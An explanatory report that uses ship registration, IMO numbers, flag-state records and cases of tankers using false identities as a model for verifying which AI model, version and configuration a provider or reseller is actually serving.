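# Ship registration, transponders and flag-state records as a model for verifying which AI model is running

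## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is an AI system that answers requests in text. A company that buys access to one chooses the model by name and sends its requests over the internet. The reply usually includes a line with the model's name, but whoever runs the server writes that line and can put anything in it. Model verification is the attempt to give the buyer better evidence that the reply came from the model it paid for.

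The question is whether the methods used to identify ships offer a design for confirming that a running AI system is the model its seller says it is. Shipping has faced a similar problem for longer, because an observer at a distance sees only a ship's outline, flag and painted name, and a crew can change all three. Governments have responded with permanent ship numbers, national registers, papers kept on board and radio transponders, which port officials and navies use to work out which ship they are dealing with.

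A user currently cannot check that a response came from the model the developer names. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this problem from a developer's perspective in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). A routing service might have swapped in another model to save money, or an attacker might have altered the text on its way to the user. A high-quality answer does not prove that the named model produced it.

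### From the developer to the answer

Suppose a researcher wants to use OpenAI's GPT-5 model but buys access from a reseller because OpenAI does not sell in the researcher's country. Several parties may be involved between the model's training and the text the researcher sees.

OpenAI trained GPT-5. Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's. A provider runs a model and answers requests to it. Only OpenAI or an authorised partner can provide GPT-5, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can provide it. The provider also sets the configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes the answers, including the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's own), the numerical precision, the sampling settings (which control how random the choice of words is), the safeguards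 and the tools. Customers send requests for a named model to the provider's endpoint, which is a network address. A reseller runs its own endpoint and charges for forwarding requests to the provider's. People may also use the model through an application, such as a medical chatbot, which may never show them the model's name.

Anyone who decides how to handle a request can swap the model. The provider can load different weights under the same name, and the application can advertise one model and call another. A reseller cannot run GPT-5 itself because it does not have the weights, so it either forwards the request and pays for the answer, or answers with another model and keeps most of the fee.

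Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers of this kind, whose services they call shadow APIs. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) These unofficial resellers claim to sell access to a developer's model, using their own credentials and without documenting where the requests go. The team found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Eleven of the 17 ran on open-source reselling software with built-in request routing, so sending a customer's request to a different model probably takes little more than a change of settings.

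Saving money is the most obvious motive for substituting one model for another. The team tested 24 endpoints at three of these services using behavioural fingerprints, which are statistical patterns in a model's answers that let an outsider recognise it. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. At two of the services, the model sold as "GPT-5" gave answers most similar to those of GLM-4-9B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Such a match is evidence of substitution but does not prove it. Saving money also does not obviously explain every case, because two services appeared to answer requests for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

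A provider can also save money by compressing the right model. A weight stored in 4 bits takes a quarter of the memory of one stored in 16, so the same chips can serve more customers, but the answers may be worse. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, reports that OpenRouter, a large routing service, allowed compressed copies unless customers opted out.

The version running can also differ from the one expected for more ordinary reasons. A provider may keep an old version running because replacing it takes work, or retire a version but keep using its name. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to answer every request for its V4 Pro model with the smaller V4.1 Flash from 14 September 2026. DeepSeek announced the change and cut its prices to match, to about a third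 for output. Still, a customer whose software kept requesting "deepseek-v4-pro" would get a different model without changing any code.

Unlicensed resale is a different sort of fraud, because the customer may get the right model from a seller who has no right to sell it. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports findings by Google's threat researchers on the theft of keys to paid AI accounts. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. One service, Jet Night, sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it ran on stolen keys. Similarly, a ship can sail under its real name but keep flying a country's flag after its registration there has lapsed.

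Model substitution means serving a different model, version or configuration from the one declared. 商傳媒 also reports that Anthropic sent some sensitive requests for its Fable 5 model to the weaker Opus 4.8, told the user, and correctly named Opus 4.8 in the reply. Because the declaration was true, this swap falls outside the definition. DeepSeek's case is harder to classify, since the public notice was accurate but the name in the customer's code was not.

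### Four claims inside one name

The statement "This is GPT-5" contains four claims: that OpenAI developed the model, that it is a particular version (such as the one whose full identifier includes the date 7 August 2025), that it runs in a particular configuration, and that this system is the one answering the current request.

Any of the four can be false while others are true. If the endpoint serves GLM-4-9B, the first is false and so are the other three. With the two Gemini models, the developer is right but the version is wrong. Configuration is the hardest of the four to verify, and a result from the shadow API study shows how much it may matter. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own endpoint and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the fingerprints at all three pointed to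 Gemini 2.5 Flash. Either the fingerprint was wrong three times, or the resellers served the right model in a way that lowered its score. Zhang and colleagues do not say which, because performance alone cannot reveal the cause. A buyer who had confirmed only the developer and the version would have had no warning of the lower score.

A full claim about configuration would have to cover more than the model's weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), which aims to make the running of models more transparent, proposes that the provider make a timestamped commitment to the weights, the rules that adjust or filter the model's output, the sampling settings and the serving code.

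The timestamp belongs to the fourth claim, which a ship illustrates best. In 1941 the crew of the German raider *Kormoran* disguised their vessel as the Dutch freighter *Straat Malakka*. A raider was an armed merchant ship of the German navy, disguised as another vessel in order to attack shipping. The *Straat Malakka*'s records were still true, but they described a ship that was somewhere else.

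Of these claims, a buyer who has tested a model before building on it cares most about version and configuration, because a change in either invalidates the tests. Lawyers have a related worry, according to 商傳媒, because under US evidence rules a party is expected to identify the system that produced an electronic record, and a router can make that impossible later.

Safety evaluators, who measure how readily a model helps with harmful requests, need all four, or their results will describe the wrong system. When tested with one method of tricking models into compliance, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions scored about 0.67. An evaluator who had bought access from a reseller would have reported the model as safer than it is.

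When harm occurs, regulators need to know early which model was involved so that they know whom to call. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that this knowledge can guide the response. But a regulator mostly works from reports that companies write about themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, distinguishes monitoring, which shows the regulator what happened, from verification, which establishes that the monitoring report is true.

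### Naming, registering, declaring, authenticating, verifying

Talk of "identifying" a ship or a model runs together five acts that different people perform and that fail in different ways.

| Act | What it consists of | The *Straat Malakka* | GPT-5 through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Giving a thing a label of its own | The owner's choice of name; the ship's signal letters | OpenAI's dated identifier |
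| Registering | Entering the label in an official record beside a responsible party | An entry in the Dutch register | An entry naming the system and its provider |
| Declaring | Asserting, on the spot, "I am the one with that label" | Flag, painted name, signal flags | The model name in the reply |
| Authenticating | Showing that the assertion comes from someone entitled to make it | The right answer to a secret challenge | OpenAI's digital signature on the reply |
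| Verifying | Checking the asserted facts against the thing itself | A boarding party in the holds | A check of the weights actually loaded |

Registering has more legal effect than the other acts but is less useful for identification. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, explains that registering ties a ship to a flag state, the country that lists the ship in its register and whose law and control it sails under. That state gains a right to protect the ship and a duty to control it. However, a register entry does not show that the ship at the dock is the one listed. The European Union's register of AI systems has the same limit: according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it records that a system exists and who provides it.

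Developers can easily train a model to declare its name and version when a user asks "Who are you?", and anyone can just as easily train or instruct a different model to give the same reply.

The line between authenticating and verifying is the one people most often miss. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, worked out what has to hold before an identity document for an AI system deserves trust. Their unit is smaller than a model, roughly a single chat session, but the reasoning carries over. They list three attacks:

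- tampering, where someone alters the document on its way to the reader;
- ID spoofing, where someone forges a document and passes it off as the issuer's;
- instance spoofing, where someone takes a genuine document and attaches it to a different system.

A digital signature protects against forgery, and an encrypted connection protects against tampering. Neither is enough to stop someone from using another party's genuine document, much as the *Kormoran* used the name of another ship, the *Straat Malakka*. Preventing this requires binding the document to the specific answer a model gives, or to a specific ship's hull.

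Chan and colleagues add that the reader must also trust the issuer, and a signature cannot establish that trust. Suppose a provider uses its own valid key to sign a statement that it runs the full-precision model, when it actually runs a compressed one. The signature would pass authentication, and only verification could show that the statement is false. One method of verification is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software and data loaded on it. A verifier can compare the attestation with a hash of the model's weights, a short string computed from the weights file that changes if any part of the file changes. Such evidence is scarce in practice. *Beyond Training* found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented running its models for customers on hardware that could produce it.

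Several writers have already used transport regulation as a model for governing AI, mostly for registration. Shruti Rajagopalan's paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), comes closest to this report's subject. It draws on the regimes for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers to set out six layers of control over AI agents (systems that act on their own), including registration, identification and verification. Her purpose is to establish liability, so that a court can find a responsible person and stop the activity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise proposes a public registry that ties an AI's actions to known humans, and Werbach's *Agents, Inc* (2026) proposes a register of agents modelled on company law. Chan and colleagues use the aircraft tail number, which is linked to a maintenance and incident history, as one of their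 precedents.

Other proposals draw on the International Maritime Organization as an institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites it as a body that monitors whether states follow agreed standards, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats it as a governance model while warning that AI cannot simply copy existing institutions. None of these proposals depends on whether the tools of ship identification could show which AI model produced an answer. A register could identify the liable owner without identifying the model.

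### What the raiders defeated

The disguised raiders are the most damaging case of ships passing as other ships, but because of when they operated, they are only limited evidence that ship identification does not work.

- **1939–1945:** The Second World War. *Kormoran* sails on its only raiding cruise on 3 December 1940.
- **1987:** IMO adopts the IMO number, seven digits that a ship keeps for life through every change of name, owner and flag. It becomes compulsory for larger ships in 1996.
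- **2002–2004:** Ships on international voyages fit AIS, the Automatic Identification System, a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position and course.
- **2004:** Ships begin to carry a Continuous Synopsis Record, a document listing their successive names, flags, owners and managers.

The raiders got past checks of flag, name, paint and signal letters. No merchant ship in 1941 had a permanent international number that a boarding officer could look up, or a transponder signal that could show its paint was a disguise.

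The raiders posed as Allied ships as well as neutral ones, though popular accounts tend to mention only the neutral disguises. The Australian National Maritime Museum's history of *Kormoran*, on sea.museum, lists its disguises in order. It left German waters as the Soviet freighter *Vyacheslav Molotov* and later became the Japanese *Sakito Maru*, when both countries were neutral. Its captain, Theodor Detmers, then chose the Dutch *Straat Malakka*. The Netherlands had been at war with Germany since May 1940. The two kinds of disguise carried different risks. A British warship had little to check a supposed Soviet freighter's story against, but the Allies directed their own merchant ships, so someone on the Allied side could in principle say where the real *Straat Malakka* was.

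The newer measures have failed in new ways. In 2017, the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the International Maritime Organization (IMO) that about 73 vessels were fraudulently flying its flag.

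## What makes it the same ship, or the same model

A ship's name, flag and owner can all change while it is in service, so none of them is much use for tracking it throughout its life. IMO created the IMO number for that purpose. The number stays the same when the name, flag or owner changes and, as IMO explains on its page about the scheme, even when the ship is converted to another type.

### A number for the hull

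SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires an identification number for every passenger ship of 100 gross tonnage or more and every cargo ship of 300 or more. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume. Fishing boats as short as 12 metres can have a number if they work outside their own country's waters. The scheme excludes warships, pleasure yachts and vessels without engines.

The data company S&P Global issues the numbers free of charge on IMO's behalf. It usually assigns a ship's number before the ship is built, as soon as the shipyard has a confirmed order. Rules adopted in December 2002 require the number to be permanently marked in a visible place on the hull or superstructure, and again inside the ship. Passenger ships carry the number on a horizontal surface, readable from the air. The number also appears on each ship's certificates.

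Shipyards sometimes cut a ship apart and rebuild it, which raises the old puzzle of how much of a thing can be replaced before it becomes a different thing. By convention, the scheme assigns the number to the hull, or to the greater part of the hull that encloses the machinery space, so a ship with a new bow keeps its old number. S&P Global never reuses the number of a scrapped ship.

The seventh digit is a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the other six. Multiply the first digit by 7, the second by 6, and so on down to the sixth by 2, then add up the results. The total should end in the seventh digit. For IMO 9074729:

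9×7 + 0×6 + 7×5 + 4×4 + 7×3 + 2×2 = 139

The total and the number both end in 9. Swapping two different neighbouring digits always produces a number that fails this test. Some other errors pass. For example, typing 9054729 lowers the total to 129, which also ends in 9.

The check digit does not protect against lies, because the rule is public. *From zombie tankers to fake IMO numbers*, by the shipping news service Lloyd's List, reports that a sanctioned tanker called *Tia* began transmitting the number 1095337 in May 2025. IMO's database contains no such number, but it passes the test because the total is 87, which ends in the check digit, 7. One in ten invented numbers would pass by luck, so whoever chose this one may not have known the rule.

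### Ships using other ships' numbers

Owners of ships under sanctions have a strong reason to get rid of the ships' numbers. Banks refuse to deal with these ships, registries refuse to list them and ports turn them away, and all three recognise them by number.

The simplest way to give a ship a false identity is to use the identification number of a ship that no longer exists. The United States sanctioned the tanker *Macho Queen* on 21 August 2025, shortly after it had loaded about two million barrels of Iranian crude oil. Five weeks later it reappeared as *Lavin*, transmitting the number of *Pedrot*, a tanker scrapped in 2018. Ship-tracking data suggest that it unloaded the oil at the Chinese port of Dongjiakou in October, still using the name *Lavin*. Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) counted 46 scrapped tankers' numbers in active use,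 up from 19 a year earlier.

A scrapped ship's number is attractive partly because the real ship no longer transmits it. When two ships transmit the same number at once, anyone watching the radio traffic can see that something is wrong. The number also has a clean history. In November 2026 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that a sanctioned tanker, *Rich Starry*, had been sailing through the Strait of Hormuz under the number of *Bow Clipper*, which breakers in India had dismantled the year before. Teige (2026), in *Iran-Linked Tanker Used a Norwegian Ship's ID*, checked both numbers in a commercial database and found a sanctions match for *Rich Starry*'s own number but none for *Bow Clipper*'s. According to The Maritime Executive's *Zombie Tankers Are Avoiding Detection in Port State Inspections* (2026), NRK found at least ten scrapped ships with Norwegian links whose identities were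 in use again. NRK also found 17 ships with false identities that had passed 28 port inspections between them.

Some operators use the number of a ship that is still in service. The tanker *Izumo*, which could carry 150,000 tonnes, switched to the number of a Chinese tug, so anyone who looked it up would have found the tug.

The most elaborate method is to obtain a genuine new number for a ship that does not exist. Boling, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Unmasked*, call this vessel identity laundering. Their team at C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 11 ships involved in it, several of them linked to fuel smuggling to North Korea. They describe a typical operation in three steps:

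1. A shipyard repaints the sanctioned ship, gives it a new name and supplies papers stating that it has just built it.
2. The operator applies for a number, enclosing the papers and photographs of the repainted ship. New ships have no number yet, so the request looks normal.
3. The crew turn off the transponder that was broadcasting the old identity and start broadcasting the new one.

The first reported case was the cargo ship *Xin Sheng Hai*, which had allegedly exported North Korean coal. On 14 December 2017 it stopped transmitting its own number, and six hours later it was transmitting as *Talent Ace*, number 8793873. The new entry listed the same gross tonnage but a build date one year earlier. *Talent Ace* obtained a registration in Togo, and apparently insurance, before South Korean authorities detained it a month later.

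An indirect version uses a second ship with a clean record. The clean ship takes the newly issued number, and the sanctioned ship takes the clean ship's old one. The sanctioned ship then has a number that has belonged to a real vessel for years, and an investigator who looks for recently issued numbers will find the wrong ship.

There may be more than the eleven ships C4ADS found, because the most successful cases are the least likely to be discovered. The IMO also lists submitting false documents to obtain ship numbers as a known method of registration fraud, so the problem was not limited to one group of smugglers.

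In December 2025 IMO (2025) replaced the scheme's rules and added a role for flag states. Any shipowner, operator or shipyard can still apply for a number, but the applicant should now inform the flag state within a month. Flag states should also review the database periodically and report inconsistencies. These checks could expose a false application if the flag state makes them and its registry is not fake. They will probably do less to stop ships from using scrapped ships' numbers, because the database entries for those numbers are already correct, as *Bow Clipper*'s was. The scheme is weak at connecting an entry to a hull, since nothing about a hull determines its number.

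### A hash for the weights

A hash is an identifier calculated from the file itself, so nobody has to issue it, and anyone who has a file of weights can calculate it. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make a different file that matches a given hash.

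A model's hash can change even when its answers don't noticeably change. GLM-4-9B, the small model that some resellers appeared to be selling as GPT-5, has about nine billion weights. If someone changed the last bit of one of them, no user would notice a difference in the answers, but the hash would be completely different. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. For this reason, *AI Identification* (2026), a proposal for a system of AI identifiers, asks each developer to choose one fixed way of writing out its weights before hashing them.

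A hash can show that two files are identical, but not who made them. To show that a release is theirs, developers can hash each file in it and sign the list of hashes with a private key that only they hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for signing models this way. Someone who downloads a signed model from an unfamiliar website can use the signature to confirm that the files are the ones the developer released.

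This is much less useful to a customer who buys answers, because the customer never receives the file. OpenAI could publish the hash of GPT-5's weights without revealing them, since nobody can recover the weights from the hash. But a dishonest provider could copy the hash into its replies while running GLM-4-9B, much as *Lavin* transmitted *Pedrot*'s number. A published hash helps only if someone trustworthy calculates the hash of the weights loaded on the machine, which is the purpose of attestation.

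Models also differ from ships because they can be in many places at once. One of the easiest tests for fraud in shipping is to look for two ships with the same number. This test doesn't work for models, because a popular model may legitimately run on thousands of machines, all with the same hash. For the same reason, a hash of the weights can never establish the last of the four claims, that this particular system answered this particular request. The session identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed avoid this problem.

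### Why one identifier is not enough

An IMO number is a lineage identifier, meaning that it stays with a ship through changes and can be used to look up the ship's history. A hash instead identifies the exact current contents of something, which makes it a content identifier.

Suppose researchers discover a dangerous flaw in a model whose weights are public, after a hundred companies have fine-tuned it (trained it a little further on their own data). Each fine-tuned copy has a new hash that looks nothing like the original's, so nobody could work out from content identifiers alone which products had inherited the flaw. Finding those products would require a lineage identifier.

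A hospital that has tested and approved a model wants to know that nobody has changed the weights since the test. A lineage identifier can't show this, because it would stay the same if somebody had changed them. IMO numbers have the same limitation. If they had existed in 1941, a German raider converted from a freighter would have kept its original number.

*AI Identification* proposes an identifier in two parts, which looks at first like an answer to both problems. The first part is for machines. The developer hashes the weights, W, and then hashes the result again together with a code for the company:

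H = SHA-256(W)

AI-ID = SHA-256(company code followed by H)

The second part is a label that people can read. The paper's example for OpenAI's GPT-4o model is US-0000000A-GPT-4O-20250613-3F7X-K9. In order, the fields are the country, the owner, the model family, the version, the registration date, four characters derived from the hash, and a two-character checksum. The checksum catches copying errors, as the last digit of an IMO number does.

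Neither part records lineage beyond a single company. A hospital supplier that fine-tuned GPT-4o would register the result under its own country, owner code and family name, and the label has no field for the parent model. Both parts are therefore closer to content identifiers, one for machines and one for people. Adding the parent model's hash to every entry would fix this for honest companies, but a dishonest one could leave the field empty and register a fine-tuned copy as a completely new model. This would be the same fraud as in the case of *Talent Ace*, an old ship with papers from a shipyard that claimed to have just built it.

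The proposal also needs a rule for how much a model can change before it requires a new identifier. A hash can't measure this, because changing a single bit produces a different hash, just as changing every weight does. The paper suggests a separate measure, the Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance, which splits two files into short byte sequences and calculates how many they share. The score runs from 0 for very similar files to 1 for very different ones, and regulators would choose the threshold for registering again. The paper acknowledges that compression or a new file format can produce a high score even when the model behaves much as before. A low score for a model whose behavior has changed seems more dangerous, because someone could weaken the model's refusals by altering a small part of the weights, and most of the file would still match.

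A more serious difficulty is proving which model is running. The paper relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which prove possession of a secret, here the model's weights, without revealing it. The paper says that hashing a large model inside such a proof isn't feasible today, and puts the practical limit for current tools below roughly 10 to 50 million weights. (GLM-4-9B has about 200 times the upper figure.) But it then defines the proof as showing that the secret weights produce the registered hash, H, which seems to require that same calculation. Proving only that the system has H would take much less computation, but the paper's registration steps put H on a shared ledger, so a system could have H without having the weights.

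The paper is presented as a conceptual framework and reports no experiments. Its identifier covers only the weights and leaves out configuration, which matters a good deal in the cases below.

### Five hard cases

In each of these cases, a customer asks for a model by name and gets something arguably the same. The table shows which of the four claims stay true. Unless otherwise noted, the seller does not disclose the change. If any of the first three claims is false, the fourth is too, because the system that answered is not the one described.

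| Case | Developer | Version | Configuration | This system answered | Would the hash of the loaded weights differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy under the original name | True | True | False | False | Yes |
| Fine-tuned copy under the original name | Partly true | False | May be true | False | Yes |
| Alias for the newest version | True | None claimed | None claimed | True | Yes, after each update |
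| Mythos 5.2 supplied as Fable 5.2 | True | True | False | False | Probably not |
| Fable 5 request answered by Opus 4.8 | True | False | False | False | Yes, for that request |
| The same, with Opus 4.8 named in the reply | True | True | True | True | It would match Opus 4.8 |

Compressing a model doesn't make the version claim false, because numerical precision is part of the configuration. But compression changes the file's hash, so a buyer who saw an unfamiliar hash couldn't tell a compressed copy of the right model from a different model. Developers could reduce the confusion by publishing a signed hash for each compressed copy they approve. If a provider then openly sold "the 4-bit copy", anyone with access to the file could check that claim. Everyone else would have to look for signs of compression in the model's answers.

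With a fine-tuned copy, even the developer claim becomes uncertain. The original developer did most of the training, but another company made the last changes, and those may have caused whatever goes wrong. A regulator investigating an incident would want to contact both. Shipping avoids this uncertainty with its rule about the machinery space, which always gives one answer, but models have no equivalent part. Developers can even average the weights of two models to make a third, and no convention determines which parent's identifier it should inherit.

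Developers often offer an alias, a name that always leads to the newest version of a model. It resembles "the 8:15 ferry", which names a service that the operator can run with any ship. An alias is hard to falsify because it doesn't specify a version. This doesn't matter for casual use, but a customer who tested the model in March and relies on the results in June may be using a different version, even though nobody has lied. The customer can avoid this by requesting a dated version, as long as the provider keeps that version running. DeepSeek's plan for V4 Pro shows the risk, because it in effect turned the name of one particular model into an alias for another.

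*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If "the same underlying model" means the same file of weights, the two have the same hash, and even a perfect check of the weights could not tell them apart. A safety evaluator would still need to know which one was being tested, since a test of Mythos could badly misrepresent what the public can get from Fable.

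An identifier for these products would have to cover the safeguards as well as the weights, as the commitment proposed in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* would. This would be difficult in practice because configurations change far more often than weights. For example, many providers insert the current date into the system prompt, so a hash of the full prompt would change every day. Someone would have to decide which parts of the configuration count towards the identifier, just as the shipping scheme had to specify which part of the hull counts.

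Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The reply named Opus 4.8, so all four claims were true of that model, even though the customer had requested Fable 5. If a provider switched models without disclosing it, only the developer claim would still be true.

When an endpoint routes requests to different models in this way, each reply needs its own identifier, because one for the endpoint does not show which model answered. Such routing also makes spot checks unreliable, because a customer who tested the endpoint with harmless questions would reach Fable 5 every time and never the model that answers sensitive ones.

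## Who keeps the register and who vouches for an entry

An identifier is of little use unless someone keeps a reliable record of what it refers to. IMO's database lists ships' numbers, but only a state can give a ship its nationality, normally by entering the ship in its national register.

Article 91 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) lets each state decide which ships may fly its flag, and those ships take its nationality. Under article 92, a ship may sail under only one flag, and on the high seas it normally answers to the flag state alone. If a ship switches between two flags for convenience, other states can treat it as having no nationality.

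In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register of its ships, make sure their officers are qualified, and hold an inquiry when one of the ships causes a serious accident on the high seas. The state must also have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. The survey matters most for identification, because it means somebody should have looked at the ship before it entered the register.

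### What ties a ship to its flag

Article 91 also requires "a genuine link between the State and the ship", but the convention doesn't define the link or specify what happens without one. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) traces the phrase to the 1950s, when shipowners were moving their ships to Panama, Liberia and Honduras for lower taxes and lighter rules. The lawyers drafting the text for the UN wanted to ensure that flag states could control their ships. One common suggestion was to require that most of a ship's ownership be in the flag state, but national practice varied so much that the drafters left the term undefined.

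The leading case is *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999), decided by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The arrest came after the ship's provisional certificate of registration expired on 12 September and before Saint Vincent issued the permanent one on 28 November, so Guinea argued that the ship had not been validly registered. Saint Vincent compared the certificate to a passport, which can expire without its holder losing their nationality.

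The tribunal treated nationality as a question of fact. It looked at the port name "Kingstown" on the stern, the papers and seal on board, and a charter contract that recorded the flag. It also gave weight to Saint Vincent's conduct as the flag state throughout the dispute. Guinea had not questioned the registration until October 1998, although it could have inspected the Vincentian register at any time, and the tribunal rejected its objection.

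The port name on a ship's stern is weak evidence of identity, because a raider's crew could paint "Kingstown" there too. The flag state's conduct is harder to fake. An AI developer could play a similar role by confirming, when asked, whether it supplies a particular endpoint. Shadow APIs would presumably fail that check, even those that forward requests to the right model.

Guinea also argued that Saint Vincent had no genuine link to the ship because it had no power over the owner or operator. ITLOS ruled that the genuine-link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better, and does not give other states grounds to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control can report the ship to its flag state, which must then investigate.

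The opposite ruling could have disrupted much of the industry. Some countries register only ships with ties to them through ownership or crew, while others run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho puts the open registries' share of the world merchant fleet at over 70 per cent, measured by the weight the ships can carry. Many are well run. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, for example, have good reputations despite limited domestic resources. A responsible registry can work from a few offices in major ports, use reputable inspection companies, and remove ships that fall below standard.

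### The record that follows a ship between flags

The Continuous Synopsis Record makes it harder for an owner to get rid of a ship's bad history by changing its flag. According to IMO's *Format and Guidelines for the Maintenance of the Continuous Synopsis Record (CSR)* (2003), passenger ships and cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more have had to carry one on international voyages since July 2004. Only the flag state can issue the documents that make up the record. They are numbered in sequence from 1 throughout the ship's life, even if its flag changes.

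Each document lists the ship's flag, registration date, IMO number, name, home port and owner. It also names the company that manages the ship's safety and the bodies that issued its safety and security certificates. The current form, reproduced in Panama Maritime Authority's *Merchant Marine Circular-183* (2026), adds identification numbers for the owner and the management company, so a company can still be traced if it changes its name.

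Suppose a ship moves from Panama's register to Liberia's:

1. Panama issues a final document showing the date on which the ship left its register.
2. Panama sends Liberia a copy of the whole file, including records from any earlier flags.
3. Liberia issues the next document in the sequence within three months.

The originals stay on board. An inspector who finds documents 1 to 4 and then 6 knows that document 5 is missing, and can ask the flag states for their copies. When a ship joins Panama's register, the owner has to submit the complete file from previous registries, or a statement from a registry that it never issued any records. Without that statement, Panama contacts the previous registry itself.

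The record can be out of date. When something changes, the ship's master or management company fills in an amendment form, and the flag state has up to three months to issue a new document. IMO therefore tells officials to consider why two papers disagree before acting on the discrepancy. This is fair to honest crews, but dishonest crews can blame the delay for discrepancies it didn't cause.

The record doesn't describe the ship physically, so an inspector can connect it to the hull only through the IMO number. A copy of a scrapped ship's record would therefore match any tanker that had taken over that ship's number.

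A similar record for AI models would supply the lineage missing from the *AI Identification* proposal. It could start with the original developer and add an entry, with a new hash, each time a company fine-tuned or compressed the model. This record would be harder to keep than a ship's. A ship has one flag state at a time, so when it changes flag, the old state knows where to send the file. When a thousand companies download the same weights, the developer may not know who they are, and each company can start a separate branch of the model's history.

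### Registries that don't exist

No binding international rules govern how a state registers ships. A 1986 UN convention would have set standards, but to take effect it needs 40 member states that together hold a quarter of the world's tonnage, and IMO counted only 15 in March 2020. In March 2025 IMO's Legal Committee decided to write guidelines instead. It expected to finish them in 2027, but *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that IMO adopted guidelines in April 2026 on checking applicants, recording owners and overseeing the registration process.

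IMO describes three kinds of registration fraud:

- **Terminated registry:** a ship keeps flying a country's flag after its registration there has ended.
- **Fraudulent representations to IMO:** somebody obtains a ship number or other IMO papers with false documents, as in the case of *Talent Ace*.
- **Falsified AIS data:** a crew changes the identity that its transponder broadcasts, sometimes to that of a completely different ship.

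In some frauds, the whole registry is fake. A company sets up a convincing website, claims to be a country's official registration office, and sells certificates. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was the first to raise the problem at IMO, when it reported the 73 or so ships mentioned earlier and complained of illegal fishing in its waters. IMO later reported cases involving seven more countries, including Fiji, Samoa and Tanzania.

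The analytics company Windward has identified 22 fraudulent registries, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*. Some imitate a real registry. Others use the name of a country that has no international registry, such as Syria or Myanmar, whose names were first used this way in the second quarter of 2026. Zimbabwe and the Kyrgyz Republic, both landlocked, have warned IMO about misuse of their flags. One of the most popular false flags in early 2026 was the Netherlands Antilles, a territory dissolved in 2010.

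IMO has responded by keeping a database of ship registries. Each government tells IMO which office or company may register ships on its behalf, and IMO lists the contacts. If a government confirms that a ship is flying its flag illegally, IMO marks the ship as "false flag" in the database until it obtains a genuine registration elsewhere. This marking depends on governments noticing and reporting the illegal use of their flags.

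IMO's list of falsely flagged ships grew from 470 at the end of 2025 to 587 in November 2026. Reports differ on the spring figure (529 or 550), but both fit a steady rise. Schuler says nearly 40 countries have reported unauthorised use of their flags. The list can grow through more reporting by governments as well as more fraud, so it's worth comparing it with counts of ships at sea.

Those counts don't show the same rise. Windward found 275 tankers in international trade broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent registry in the second quarter of 2026, slightly fewer than the 290 in the first. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026), from a research group that tracks Russian energy exports, found that the number of "shadow" vessels flying false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026. (These are ships that carry Russian fuel while avoiding sanctions.)

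Windward also estimates that 62 per cent of the roughly 430 tankers in the Iranian trade, or about 267, are falsely flagged. The figures don't quite fit together, since 267 and 45 add up to more than 275, but they suggest that most falsely flagged tankers now carry Iranian oil.

### Real registries that don't control their ships

Many of the Russian "shadow" vessels have moved to a real register. CREA found that 107 joined Russia's own register between January 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 87 per cent were already under sanctions, and 56 per cent had flown at least one false flag after being sanctioned. CREA attributes the fall in false flags to European detentions, which focused on ships without a valid nationality. The ships now have a valid nationality, but they are the same ageing tankers, and CREA says they have no insurance. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz*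 exploded in the Mediterranean and drifted for over a month. Russia did not try to salvage it, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with it.

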